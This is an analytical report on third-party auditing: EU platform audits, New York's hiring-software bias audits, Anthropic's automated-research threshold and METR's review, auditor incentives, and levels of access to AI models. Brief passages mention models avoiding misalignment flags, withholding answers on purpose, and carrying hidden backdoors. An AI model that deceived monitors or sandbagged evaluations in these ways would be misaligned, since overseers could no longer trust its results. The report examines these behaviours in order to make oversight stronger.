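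Suppose three platforms each set their own time limit for handling reports. The first allows seven days and typically takes six. The second allows 24 hours and takes 20. The third allows 12 hours and takes 15. If the auditors accept these limits as benchmarks, the first two platforms pass and the third fails, although it is nearly ten times as fast as the first. The platforms would also learn that setting an ambitious benchmark makes them more likely to fail an audit.

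Platforms began publishing the first round of audit reports in late 2024, most of them by large accounting firms, and the opinions were hard to compare for other reasons too. Some auditors gave no opinion on duties that the Commission was already investigating. The Act allows this if the auditor explains why, but it meant there was no audit opinion on the duties where regulators had most reason to be suspicious. The overall opinions give readers little information because a single negative conclusion makes the whole opinion negative, so a platform that breaks one minor duty can receive the same opinion as one that breaks dozens. To compare platforms, readers have to go through the reports duty by duty and work out which benchmark each auditor accepted.

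Unlike the first disinformation code, the Act requires auditors to reach a separate conclusion on each duty, and it requires a platform that receives a less than positive opinion to answer the auditor's recommendations within a month. Auditors still lack a common set of benchmarks, which the Commission could write without changing the Act.

### New York's audits of hiring software

New York City took nearly the opposite approach in Local Law 144, which it began enforcing in July 2023. The law covers software that scores or ranks job applicants. An employer that uses such software must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year. The employer must also post a summary of the results and notify applicants.

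The city prescribed the measure. The auditor calculates the tool's selection rate for each sex, racial and ethnic group, and divides each rate by that of the group the tool selects most often. If a tool selects 40 of 100 men and 28 of 100 women, the impact ratio for women is 0.28 / 0.40, or 0.7. US federal guidelines have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. The city's law sets no minimum, so an employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.7, or even 0.2, complies by publishing the figure.

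The larger problem with the law is its scope. The city's rules cover a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces a human decision, for instance because its score counts for more than any other factor. The employer decides whether its tool meets that definition, so an employer that lets its managers consider other factors as well can conclude that the tool isn't covered and that it has no obligations to the public.

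In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents, as a job applicant would. The students found audit reports from 18 employers, fewer than 5 percent, and notices to applicants from 13. The other employers may have broken the law, used no such software, or used it and decided that the law didn't cover them. An outsider can't tell these cases apart, so the researchers couldn't say how many employers had broken the law. They called this situation "null compliance".

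The city department responsible for enforcement did little better. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of its work. The Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases of non-compliance among 32 companies where the department had found only one. The department also relied on complaints from the public, but three-quarters of the auditors' test calls about hiring software to the city's helpline never reached the department.

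One public body found one problem among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's auditors found 17 potential problems among 32. The auditors had no power to rule that anyone had broken the law, and some of the 17 may have had a good explanation. But a gap that wide suggests that the two bodies applied different tests. A simple part of the remedy would be to require every employer above a certain size to post either an audit or a signed statement that it uses no covered tool. Posting neither would then be a breach, and a student with a web browser could find it.

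### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

AI developers' safety frameworks contain their own thresholds, and the clearest dispute about one took place in November 2026. It concerned the danger that AI speeds up AI research, so that each model helps build a stronger successor before anyone has made sure the last one is safe. According to *Autonomy Threat Models*, a summary by hugobowne, Anthropic in spring 2026 described this danger as AI that can do all the work of big, leading research teams in fields that matter to international security, or can "otherwise dramatically accelerate" that work.

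Anthropic's warning threshold gives "dramatically" a measurable meaning. *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI*, from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, describes the threshold as the point where AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its own AI development. The threshold is an early warning, so a company can cross it while the immediate danger is still small, but crossing it matters because those safeguards should be in place.

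In its August 2026 risk report, which covered its models as of 15 July, Anthropic said it had not reached this point. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported the company's reasoning that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI.

Anthropic gave METR a private version of the report and extensive internal data. In its 5 November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. METR researcher Ajeya Cotra went further, saying that from her reading of her colleagues' work and Anthropic's policy, the company seemed to have crossed it. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reproduced her comment.

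The two sides were close on the facts. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic had written that progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2", and METR calculated 1.97 from Anthropic's private numbers. Taken literally, that figure supports Anthropic's claim, but nobody can measure the pace of research to two decimal places. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a separate study, gave a best estimate of a doubling and a possible range of 1.3 to 3 times. With a range that wide, the verdict depends on who has the burden of proof. Anthropic fails if it must show that it is below the threshold, but passes if METR must show that it is above.

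The choice of measure is also open to argument. Anthropic's August statement compared its research with what its staff would achieve without AI, whereas METR's estimate compares recent progress with progress in earlier years. These comparisons can give different results because AI may not be the only cause of the change. METR's best guess was that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the speed-up. If that means 80 percent of the extra speed, AI added 0.8 × 0.97, or about 0.78, which makes the rate due to AI about 1.78 times the old one. 80,000 Hours reports that the philosopher Toby Ord read the same series of test scores as showing progress only 1.4 times as fast, because he treated one model's leap as the one-off effect of a much larger training run. The same data can thus yield 1.97, 1.78 or 1.4, depending on choices that a criterion could have fixed in advance.

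Anthropic replied the day METR published its findings. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder and, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, the company's responsible scaling officer, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was "hard to say exactly how much", in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints in full. He didn't say whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold, but he promised a report within weeks on where the company stood against its policy.

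Anthropic made two statements about the threshold that seem to conflict. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic wrote in the system card for its new model Claude Mythos 5.2, published on 9 November, that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, in a filing for its planned stock market listing, the company said that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

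Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the company's research as a whole. The criterion doesn't specify which of these it applies to. If the threshold applies to a model, Anthropic can release each new model after finding that it hasn't met the threshold, even if the company as a whole has. If it applies to the company, the safeguards are required now. The filing also doesn't resolve METR's original point, which was about the July models. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic said it was evaluating the implications.

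Despite its gaps, the written threshold gave METR a specific claim to test. An auditor can't find that a company has "plausibly" passed a threshold the company never defined. Within five days of METR's review, Anthropic had taken a position in a public filing on whether it had crossed the threshold. The review may not have caused this, since an earlier version of the filing had already said that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold, and a company preparing to sell shares has legal reasons to tell investors about such things. But the filing could be this specific only because the policy contained a threshold to refer to.

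### A developer that can rewrite its thresholds

METR could dispute how Anthropic read its own threshold but couldn't stop the company from changing the threshold. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons among its policy changes. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the weapons threshold used to cover AI that can "significantly help" dangerous groups and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic wrote in the *Risk Report* that its models may give such groups significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold.

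Under the old wording, a model that may provide significant uplift would have crossed the threshold or come very close to it. There may be good reasons for the change. "Significantly help" is vague, and a textbook could arguably meet it. Replacing an expert whom few groups can hire is more definite and perhaps a better sign of danger. But when the new wording and the favourable result appear in the same document, a reader can't tell whether the new criterion is better or just more convenient.

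In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz concluded from the policy's rewrite earlier in the year that the company can change the contents at any time, so the policy's central principle is trust. He called it "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", which is a fair description of any standard a company writes for itself. An auditor can reduce the problem by judging the first report after a change under both the old and new wording. If the two verdicts agree, the change did no harm to that report, but if they differ, the company has to defend the new wording openly.

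### Box-ticking, training to the test and ageing criteria

One drawback of fixed criteria is that a company may do only what the wording requires. PwC's clean opinion on Facebook's documented privacy controls may be an example. A company can satisfy a criterion like "the company has a monitoring policy" just by writing a document. The rewritten promise at the start of this section is harder to satisfy on paper, because the auditor plants violations and counts how many the staff catch. Outcome criteria like this take more work, and they need a decision rule because chance affects the results.

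Written criteria can also distort what an auditor looks at. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that automatic grading favours abilities that a machine can easily score over those the auditor cares about. It recommends checking a sample of the automatic scores against human judgments and using automatically graded tests alongside other methods. A criterion for monitoring could likewise combine the staged violations with a few long interviews, so that an auditor who hears something alarming has a place to record it.

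Another objection is that developers will train to the test. If a developer knows the exact questions, its model can learn the answers and score well without being any safer. This can happen by accident when published questions end up in training data. The network therefore suggests keeping questions or answers private. The criterion can still be public. In the monitoring example, the developer would know the one-hour limit and the 90 percent threshold, but the auditor would invent new violations each time.

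For AI, the most serious objection is that criteria age quickly. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's clearest tests no longer measure improvements in its models. In February, the company had already resorted to the staff survey because most of the older tests had become too easy for its models. A threshold on a test that every new model passes can't distinguish a dangerous model from a harmless one. A developer committed to such a test for years would either treat every model as dangerous or ignore its own rule.

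Scheduled revision solves much of the problem of outdated criteria. If the developer and auditor agree to review their criteria every six months, the developer can replace an outdated test at a review rather than in the week a result is due. New models may still make a criterion useless between reviews. The auditor then needs permission to depart from that criterion, provided the auditor records what changed, why, and how the change affected the result. The network asks for the same record when auditors adjust their prompts or scoring during a test. Readers can use the record to judge whether a departure was reasonable, and having to write it discourages departures that would be hard to justify.

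Some people in the field would replace thresholds with reasoned arguments about risk, which can take account of anything relevant. Anthropic has moved in that direction with its risk reports. Yet when Anthropic reviewed its older, threshold-based policy, it said one of the policy's successes was pushing the company to develop stronger safeguards. This is the company's own account, but it is somewhat more believable because it goes against the company's interest in having more freedom.

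An auditor can report both whether a developer has crossed a threshold and how high the risk is. METR's November review found that Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold but that the risk was low. Readers told only about the risk would have had no reason to ask whether the promised safeguards were due, while readers told only about the threshold might have thought that a catastrophe was close.

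## Why auditors defer to the companies they audit

A written threshold lets an auditor identify a breach, but the auditor still has to be willing to report it. In November, METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic about whether the company had crossed its own threshold. But METR will need Anthropic's permission to examine the next model before release, and any auditor in that position has a reason to soften its findings. In most other industries, auditors have another reason, because the companies they examine pay them.

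### Money, choice, access and familiarity

An auditor might soften a finding it still believes if the developer objects. Suppose a draft report concludes that a developer's monitoring misses a fifth of the dangerous actions its AI agents take. The developer might call the test unrealistic and ask for milder wording, and the auditor might agree.

The most obvious reason is that the developer pays the auditor. The developer also chooses the auditor and can replace it the next year, which gives the developer influence even if someone else pays. Even when no one pressures an auditor, if developers prefer lenient firms, those firms will get the work and strict ones will eventually close.

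A developer can influence even an auditor that takes no money from it, because the developer decides who may see its unreleased models and internal records for future audits. An organisation that exists to study the most advanced models can't do much of its work if developers stop giving it access.

Staff may also move between developers and auditors, and the two may think alike. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) points out that some auditors will have come from AI companies and may still own shares they can't yet sell. Others may hope for a job at a company they audit. Even an auditor with no such interest may have spent years building similar systems and find the developer's explanations natural. That auditor feels no pressure and would sincerely deny being biased.

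Fixing one of these causes can leave the others in place. An auditor that refuses fees still needs access, and a regulator that assigns auditors at random may still pick one who used to work for the developer.

### When deference pays

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows when an auditor gains by giving way. Suppose an adverse report would cost the auditor 4 units of future work. A false clean report costs it nothing unless someone exposes it, in which case the auditor pays a penalty of 20 units in fines and lost clients. If the chance of exposure is 10 percent, the expected penalty is 0.1 × 20 = 2 units. That is less than the 4 units that honesty would cost, so deference pays. At a 30 percent chance of exposure, the expected penalty is 6 units and deference stops paying. In general, it pays when

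q × F < L

Here q is the chance of exposure, F is the penalty and L is the work the auditor would lose by being honest. The auditor breaks even when q equals L / F, which is 20 percent in this example. An auditor that depends three times as heavily on the client would lose 12 units and break even at 60 percent. A small auditor with few clients therefore needs closer supervision than a large one to have the same incentive to be honest.

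Raising the penalty works only up to a point, because an auditor can't lose more than it has. The calculation leaves out conscience, and many auditors will report a breach even when doing so hurts them. It also doesn't describe auditors who share the company's view, since they don't believe there is anything to expose.

### A trial with 473 polluting factories

The best evidence on whether changing auditors' incentives makes them more honest comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to change the audit rules for some factories and not others (*Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

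Since 1996, Gujarat had required its most polluting factories to commission an environmental audit every year. The factory hired and paid the auditor, who was supposed to visit in three different seasons, measure the pollution and report to the regulator. The regulator could strike off an auditor who filed false reports, and no audit firm could work for the same factory more than three years in a row. But factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported.

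The trial covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them in textiles. The researchers randomly placed 233 under new rules and left 240 under the old ones for comparison. The new rules ran for two years, 2009 and 2010, and made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid every auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
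- Technical staff from engineering colleges made back-checks, repeating a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings. They measured the same pollutants in the same places, typically about ten days later and without warning.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average stayed the same.

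Even a 20 percent rate of back-checks threatens an auditor who repeatedly invents readings. If an auditor invents readings at ten factories, the chance that at least one gets checked is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89 percent. Pollution varies from day to day, so an honest auditor's reading can also differ from the back-check, but an auditor whose readings are always lower will have trouble explaining why.

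Towards the end of the second year, the researchers also made surprise back-checks at factories under the old rules, where auditors expected no checks. For particulates, a form of air pollution, the auditors reported that 93 percent of these factories were within the legal limit, including 73 percent that were between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. The back-checks found only 19 percent in that range and 59 percent above the limit. The auditors had apparently made up results that showed compliance without looking suspiciously good. Across all pollutants, 29 percent of readings falsely showed compliance.

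Under the new rules, the rate of false compliance was 23 percentage points (about 80 percent) lower. But some false reporting continued. Auditors placed 39 percent of particulate readings in the band just below the limit, compared with 14 percent in the back-checks.

Several audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two sets and found that firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report compliance at factories under the new rules. This makes it unlikely that the new rules had simply attracted more honest or more skilled firms. Many of the Gujarat auditors reported accurately once their incentives changed, even though they may have had close ties to their clients. This bears on an older argument by Max Bazerman and other researchers that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests can't stay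 impartial.

A separate survey about six months after the last audits also found that factories under the new rules polluted less than those in the comparison group, by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of the usual spread between readings). Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of the result. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

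The share of readings within the legal limit barely rose, because the dirtiest factories made most of the pollution cuts and many remained over the limit. These factories were also the most likely to be punished if an audit was accurate. When the regulator's own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the factory's utilities in over 70 percent of cases. For readings less than 1.5 times the limit, it did so in fewer than 10 percent. Accurate audits seem to have changed behaviour mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them.

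### Which change made the auditors honest?

Because factories were assigned at random, the trial shows that the package as a whole worked. It can't show which changes were responsible, because every factory under the new rules got all of them. The results would look the same if the back-checks had produced nearly all of the effect, or if none of the changes would have worked without the others.

To separate the effects of the four changes, Duflo and colleagues would have had to split the 473 factories into 16 groups of about 30, one for each combination. They judged the sample too small even to test each change on its own. They also doubted that some of the changes would do much alone. Auditors who earn more but face no checks can keep the extra money and go on inventing readings. If factories still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency remains valuable even with back-checks. If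 a regulator assigns the auditors but sets their fee too low, they can't afford to take the samples.

In the calculation above, all the changes favoured honest reporting. Random assignment reduced L, because an auditor could no longer lose a client by annoying it. Back-checks raised q, and the higher fee may have raised F, because a struck-off auditor would lose better-paid work.

Two findings offer some evidence about the effects of individual changes, though neither comes from a random comparison. Auditors were paid for accuracy only from the second year, when the pollution they reported under the new rules rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other group. This suggests the bonus had an effect of its own, unless something else changed for those factories at the same time. Audit firms also reported more accurately at factories under the old rules if another of their clients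 under those rules had recently had a surprise back-check, perhaps because the firms realised that checks could now happen anywhere.

Reporting under the new rules also improved in the first year, before anyone had announced a penalty for inaccuracy. Auditors may have guessed that the regulator would eventually use the back-checks against them. The effect might fade if they learned that the regulator never did, or if they colluded with the people doing the back-checks, but two years is too short to tell whether it would.

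### Who pays and who returns in factory audits

Clothing, toy and electronics brands hire auditors to look for child labour, blocked fire exits and other abuses at their suppliers' factories. These audits can fail badly. In 2012 a fire killed hundreds of workers at a factory in Pakistan, some trapped behind locked exits, weeks after auditors had certified its working conditions.

*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) examined 16,795 audits that one large auditing company carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. The auditors reported an average of 6.5 violations per audit. The researchers compared audits of the same factory, so lasting differences between factories, such as their industry or country, couldn't explain the results. They also adjusted for how many times the company had audited the factory before, because factories tend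 to fix problems after an audit.

| Feature of the audit | Violations reported |
|---|---|
| The factory or its agent paid, instead of the buyer | 8 percent fewer |
| Someone on the team had audited the factory before | 4 percent fewer |
| All-female team, compared with an all-male team | About 5 percent more |
| Mixed team, compared with an all-male team | 7 percent more |
| Each extra training course taken by the best-trained member | About 2 percent more |

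Teams with longer-serving auditors also reported more violations, although each additional year made less difference. A graduate degree made no clear difference.

The payment result fits the incentive calculation. The effect of a returning auditor has several possible explanations. The auditor may become friendly with the factory's managers, or may keep looking for the problems found last time and overlook new ones. A new auditor would help in either case, but would need time to learn how the factory works.

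An 8 percent difference is only about half a violation per audit. It can't be compared directly with the Gujarat results, because Short and colleagues counted reported violations and had no back-checks to show how many each team missed. Payment also gave these factories less power than the Gujarat factories had. The buyers nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay, so a factory that paid for its audit usually couldn't avoid having one. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that payment does more damage when the company that pays also decides whether it is audited and by whom.

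The payment terms weren't randomly assigned either. The auditing company said in interviews that buyers did not use a factory's record to decide who would pay, but a hidden difference between the two kinds of audit could still explain part of the gap.

### The same pressures on AI auditors

AI auditors face all these pressures, to different degrees. METR has removed the most obvious one, financial dependence on the companies it audits. Donations provide most of its funding, and METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies. It also refuses donations from employees of the leading developers. But developers give it access to unreleased models and free use of released ones. According to NPR, METR disclosed in a report that receiving these benefits "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies".

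The free computing can be worth a lot. In August 2026, METR (2026) described how an intruder had stolen one of its access keys and run up about $600,000 of model use in three weeks. METR didn't have to pay, because the developer had granted the credits for free. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a $600,000 donation for computing that the nonprofit, which studies trends in AI, received in July 2026 from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder. An AI research organisation can therefore get computing on this scale without relying on a developer's generosity.

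METR's published disagreements with Anthropic are good evidence that METR will criticise a company it depends on, but readers can't tell from them whether it left out other criticisms.

Accenture, the consultancy that agreed to place evaluators inside Anthropic, has a more ordinary conflict of interest. It already had a business relationship with another part of Anthropic, promoting the company's AI tools to businesses, and a damaging report could hurt those sales. Koivula and Tlaie cite the best-known precedent, Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts. NPR found that neither Accenture's nor Anthropic's press release about the evaluation work addressed the conflict. Nobody has shown that Accenture softened a finding. It is also far larger than METR or SecureBio and could survive losing Anthropic as a client, though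 it would still have a commercial reason to avoid that.

Small auditors have little power to negotiate. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "can almost dictate terms to them". SecureBio's four days with Astra and METR's early history both fit that description. According to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, METR first worked on GPT-4 and Claude under non-disclosure agreements and had no right to tell outsiders what it found. It also lacked the access it needed for a proper evaluation, and asked people not to describe the work as an audit. METR now publishes detailed reviews, so its position has improved, but the developers still decide whether to give it access.

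Developers also compete with auditors for staff. *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that people with the right mix of skills often receive lucrative offers from the companies they would be auditing. The article is about AVERI, an institute that promotes AI auditing but does not conduct audits. Its founder, Miles Brundage, spent seven years at OpenAI, and it accepts donations from current and former non-executive employees of AI developers. Brundage describes these donors as people who "would love to see more accountability". METR's stricter rule is safer for an organisation that judges particular companies, because readers don't have to guess at a donor's motives. Still, Brundage may well be right about his donors, and former insiders know where to look for problems.

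### What auditors and developers can do about it

An auditor can refuse fees, as METR does for its risk assessments. Suppose that half of the 4 units an honest auditor stands to lose in the earlier calculation are fees and half are access. Refusing fees then cuts the loss to 2 units and the break-even chance of exposure from 20 percent to 10 percent. This makes the audit more trustworthy, but the auditor could still lose access.

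Refusing fees also limits how much auditing anyone can do. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should receive fair pay and that the field should model itself on larger, well-established industries. Apollo has an interest in being paid, but its argument is reasonable, because donations may not keep up with the demand for audits. Organisations can also come to depend on a donor. Epoch AI received $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026, and few organisations could easily replace a donor that large. Depending on a donor is still better for an auditor than depending on a developer, since the auditor is not examining the donor.

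Epoch AI's experience shows that an organisation funded by donations can still have a conflict of interest if it also takes a company's money for a particular project. *AI benchmarking organization criticized for waiting to disclose funding from OpenAI* (2025) reports that Epoch did not reveal until December 2024 that OpenAI had supported the creation of FrontierMath, Epoch's test of advanced mathematics. Critics accused Epoch of impropriety. Earlier disclosure would have let readers take the conflict into account from the start, though it would not have removed it.

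Auditors' reputations suffer only from mistakes that people discover. This limits another argument that defenders of the present system can use, DeAngelo's point that auditors have a reputation to protect. The argument has some support in Gujarat, where Duflo and colleagues found signs in related research that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more. Yet false reporting was still common there under the old rules, when there were no back-checks and hardly anyone could discover the errors. Duflo and colleagues add that recent American history shows the same weakness in markets with only a few large firms, where reputation should matter most. AI auditors are in a similar position whenever only the developer has the evidence against a report.

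Changing auditors every few years gives a developer a fresh view, which the factory audits suggest has some value. Two auditors who examine the same model can also expose each other's mistakes, much as the back-checks did in Gujarat. But having more auditors can make deference worse if the company chooses among them. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms, and competition drove the price of an audit below the cost of doing it honestly. Short and colleagues cite earlier research in which auditors were more lenient when they faced more competition. Using several auditors can help only if the developer can't drop a strict one or publish only the most favorable report.

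The most direct remedy is to have someone other than the audited company choose and pay the auditor. Koivula and Tlaie propose a common fund to which the leading AI companies would each contribute 0.05 percent of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, about $10 million to $50 million for each large company. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, select the auditors and pay them. Auditors would rotate regularly and have a protected way to report interference.

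The Gujarat trial is the closest evidence for such a fund, but there the researchers raised the money for the central pool themselves, so no factory could threaten to stop contributing, and the regulator required factories to accept the auditor they were given. Under Koivula and Tlaie's plan, the developers would supply most of the money, and the Frontier Model Forum, their own industry body, would help set up the fund. A developer that disliked its audits could leave unless a law or a binding contract prevented it. The fund would weaken the link between an individual auditor's income and its findings, but auditors as a group would still depend on the developers' goodwill.

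Customers, investors or insurers could also pay for audits. Brundage told Kahn that insurers might require an audit before covering a business that relies on AI, and one specialist insurer, the AI Underwriting Company, has donated to AVERI. An insurer that would have to pay for an accident has good reason to want to learn about problems early. The factory audits offer modest support for changing who pays, because auditors reported more violations when the buyer paid than when the factory did. But those buyers could stop ordering from a factory that refused to let the auditor in. An AI auditor sent by an insurer or a common fund would need backing from someone with similar power over the developer, because the developer could otherwise refuse to show it the model.

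## Access before release: models, documents and time

A developer that lets an auditor in still decides what to show it and for how long. Those decisions determine which claims the auditor can test and which it can only repeat. Suppose a developer claims that its new model gives no meaningful help to someone building a biological weapon. That claim depends on what the model knows, whether its safeguards work, what it learned in training and whether the company followed its own rules. An auditor needs a different kind of access to check each one.

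### What each kind of access lets an auditor test

An auditor who has only a developer's public documents, such as its system cards and safety framework, can check whether they agree with each other and whether the published numbers support the conclusions. For example, OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra reports that, in a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The auditor can point out that the number of flags would also fall if Astra had become better at avoiding detection. But the auditor has to rely on OpenAI's account of what the tasks were and how much misbehaviour the flags missed.

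By querying the released model, an auditor can test whether the product refuses dangerous requests, but not what the model could do for someone who got past the refusals. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) adds that limits on the number of queries may leave too few answers for a reliable result. If an auditor makes n similar attempts and all fail, it can be 95 percent confident only that the true success rate is below about 3/n. After 300 failures, that limit is 1 percent, which may be too high if attackers can try thousands of times. Any danger the auditor finds is already present in a model the public can use.

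To measure what a model can do without its safeguards, an auditor needs a version that lacks them, preferably before release. The developer can switch off the filters that screen questions and answers, or supply a "helpful-only" model that it has not trained to refuse. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* covers both a launch candidate and a "railfree" variant. The railfree variant beat every model SecureBio had previously tested on a task about DNA synthesis screening, the checks that DNA manufacturers run to catch dangerous orders. It found a way past certain screening systems, though a malicious actor would find the method inconvenient in practice. Refusals might have hidden this result from an auditor with only the launch candidate.

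Testing a version without safeguards doesn't show that the safeguards on the released version work. OpenAI said it had addressed a weakness in GPT-5.5's defences against hacking requests and that its own external testing campaigns had confirmed the fix, but the UK AI Security Institute could not properly test the final configuration. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release.

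Access to a model's reasoning helps an auditor test whether a low score reflects a lack of ability. A reasoning trace might contain the right answer and a plan to withhold it. The auditor still depends on the developer's assurances about the model's training, as METR did with GPT-5.

Auditors can learn more about a model if they see its probabilities as well as its answers. At each step, a language model gives a probability to every possible next word or part of a word. Suppose a model gives one particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries. An auditor who only reads answers needs about 30,000 tries for a 95 percent chance of seeing it. With the probabilities, the auditor can calculate the chance of that answer directly by multiplying the probabilities of its successive words, but this only works for answers the auditor has already thought of.

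An even deeper level of access covers the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, and the activations, the values it calculates while handling a request. An auditor with this access can test a claim that the model isn't hiding an ability, for example by altering the activations and seeing whether the ability appears. According to Charnock and colleagues, such methods have uncovered behaviour in openly available models that ordinary questioning missed, but no outside auditor had tried them on a closed model by January 2026. Even an auditor with complete access to one model's weights relies on the developer's word that staff don't use a different, less restricted model internally.

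Training records let an auditor test a claim about what went into the model, such as that the developer removed papers on dangerous viruses, but they don't prove that the developer has handed over all the records. Brundage and colleagues suggest "compute accounting", tracking a company's use of computing power so that a large unexplained gap could reveal a secret training run. They admit that this is technically hard, and that less demanding audits will probably have to take claims about computing on trust. Developers also guard these records closely. Charnock and colleagues found no leading developer that appeared to have given auditors more than a broad outline of its training data, such as which topics it excluded.

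Internal documents include full test reports, incident records, decision logs and meeting notes. With them, an auditor can check whether the company followed its release procedure or published only its favourable results. METR needed Anthropic's private numbers to calculate how much the company's research had sped up. For GPT-5, METR received much less detail about OpenAI's internal tests, just an attestation that METR's findings did not contradict them. Even with internal documents, the auditor must trust that the developer withheld no important file and that managers didn't make the release decision in an unrecorded conversation.

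One kind of access often can't replace another. For example, Charnock and colleagues expect auditors to have great difficulty finding a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave, by questioning the model, even if they can read all of its training data. They expect access to the model's internals to make the backdoor easier to find.

### Three access levels and the meaning of "appropriate"

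The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks developers who sign it to give outside auditors "appropriate" access, but doesn't say what that means in practice. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access to make the term more concrete.

At Access Level 1, the auditor can query the model before release, including versions without safeguards, read its reasoning and switch the filters on and off. The developer also describes its training data in broad terms, makes statements about its own test results and shares details of how its safeguards perform. Access Level 2 adds the probabilities behind the model's answers and the filters' responses. The auditor can also train the model further on its own data, which can reveal abilities that questioning doesn't, and gets a detailed description of the developer's test methods. At Access Level 3, the auditor has full access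 to activations, detailed information on the training data and complete internal test reports. Levels 1 and 2 call for at least 20 business days, and Level 3 for more.

The Code offers three standards by which access could count as appropriate, and Charnock and colleagues match one level to each:

- "Best practice" means methods that developers already accept as the best way to assess serious risks. This corresponds to Level 1.
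- "The state of the art" means the forefront of research and technology, beyond best practice. This corresponds to Level 2.
- "More innovative" means anything more advanced than the state of the art. This corresponds to Level 3.

This is their interpretation, and the Code leaves room for others. They judged current practice from public information, so developers may be giving more access privately. They also warn that meeting one of these standards may not be enough to comply with the Code.

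If a standard is based on what developers already accept, developers could lower it by all giving less access. The Code partly guards against this by stating separately that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations. Some recent testing didn't reach even Level 1 by that figure. Outside auditors had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Charnock and colleagues would use Level 1 for minor updates and low-risk models, Level 2 for significant jumps in ability, and Level 3 for still larger jumps where the decision to release depends on the auditor's results. This is sensible, but someone has to judge the size of the jump before the audit starts, usually with only the developer's own tests as evidence. A developer that underestimates its model would therefore give the auditor too little access to discover the mistake. One solution is to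 start every audit at Level 1 and let the auditor ask for more access if its first results are worrying. Charnock and colleagues think developers could already offer Level 2 without significant security risks.

### Four levels of assurance

Access levels describe what a developer provides, while Brundage and colleagues' four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) grade the auditor's conclusion, including how far it applies to the whole company.

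| Level | Scope | Access | Duration | Resistance to deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | One AI system and the decisions about it | Queries to several versions, reasoning traces, some internal information and written statements from staff | A few weeks to a few months | Finds glaring gaps, but would miss intentional concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | One or more systems and the company's wider practices | Some model internals, samples of training and test logs, records of decisions and interviews across departments | Months at least | Finds carelessness and cherry-picked results, but could miss a secret system or lasting concealment |
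| AAL-3, high | All company activities | Full access to every model, relevant staff and internal messages about safety | Several years | Finds most concealment, but could miss collusion or tampering with the monitoring tools |
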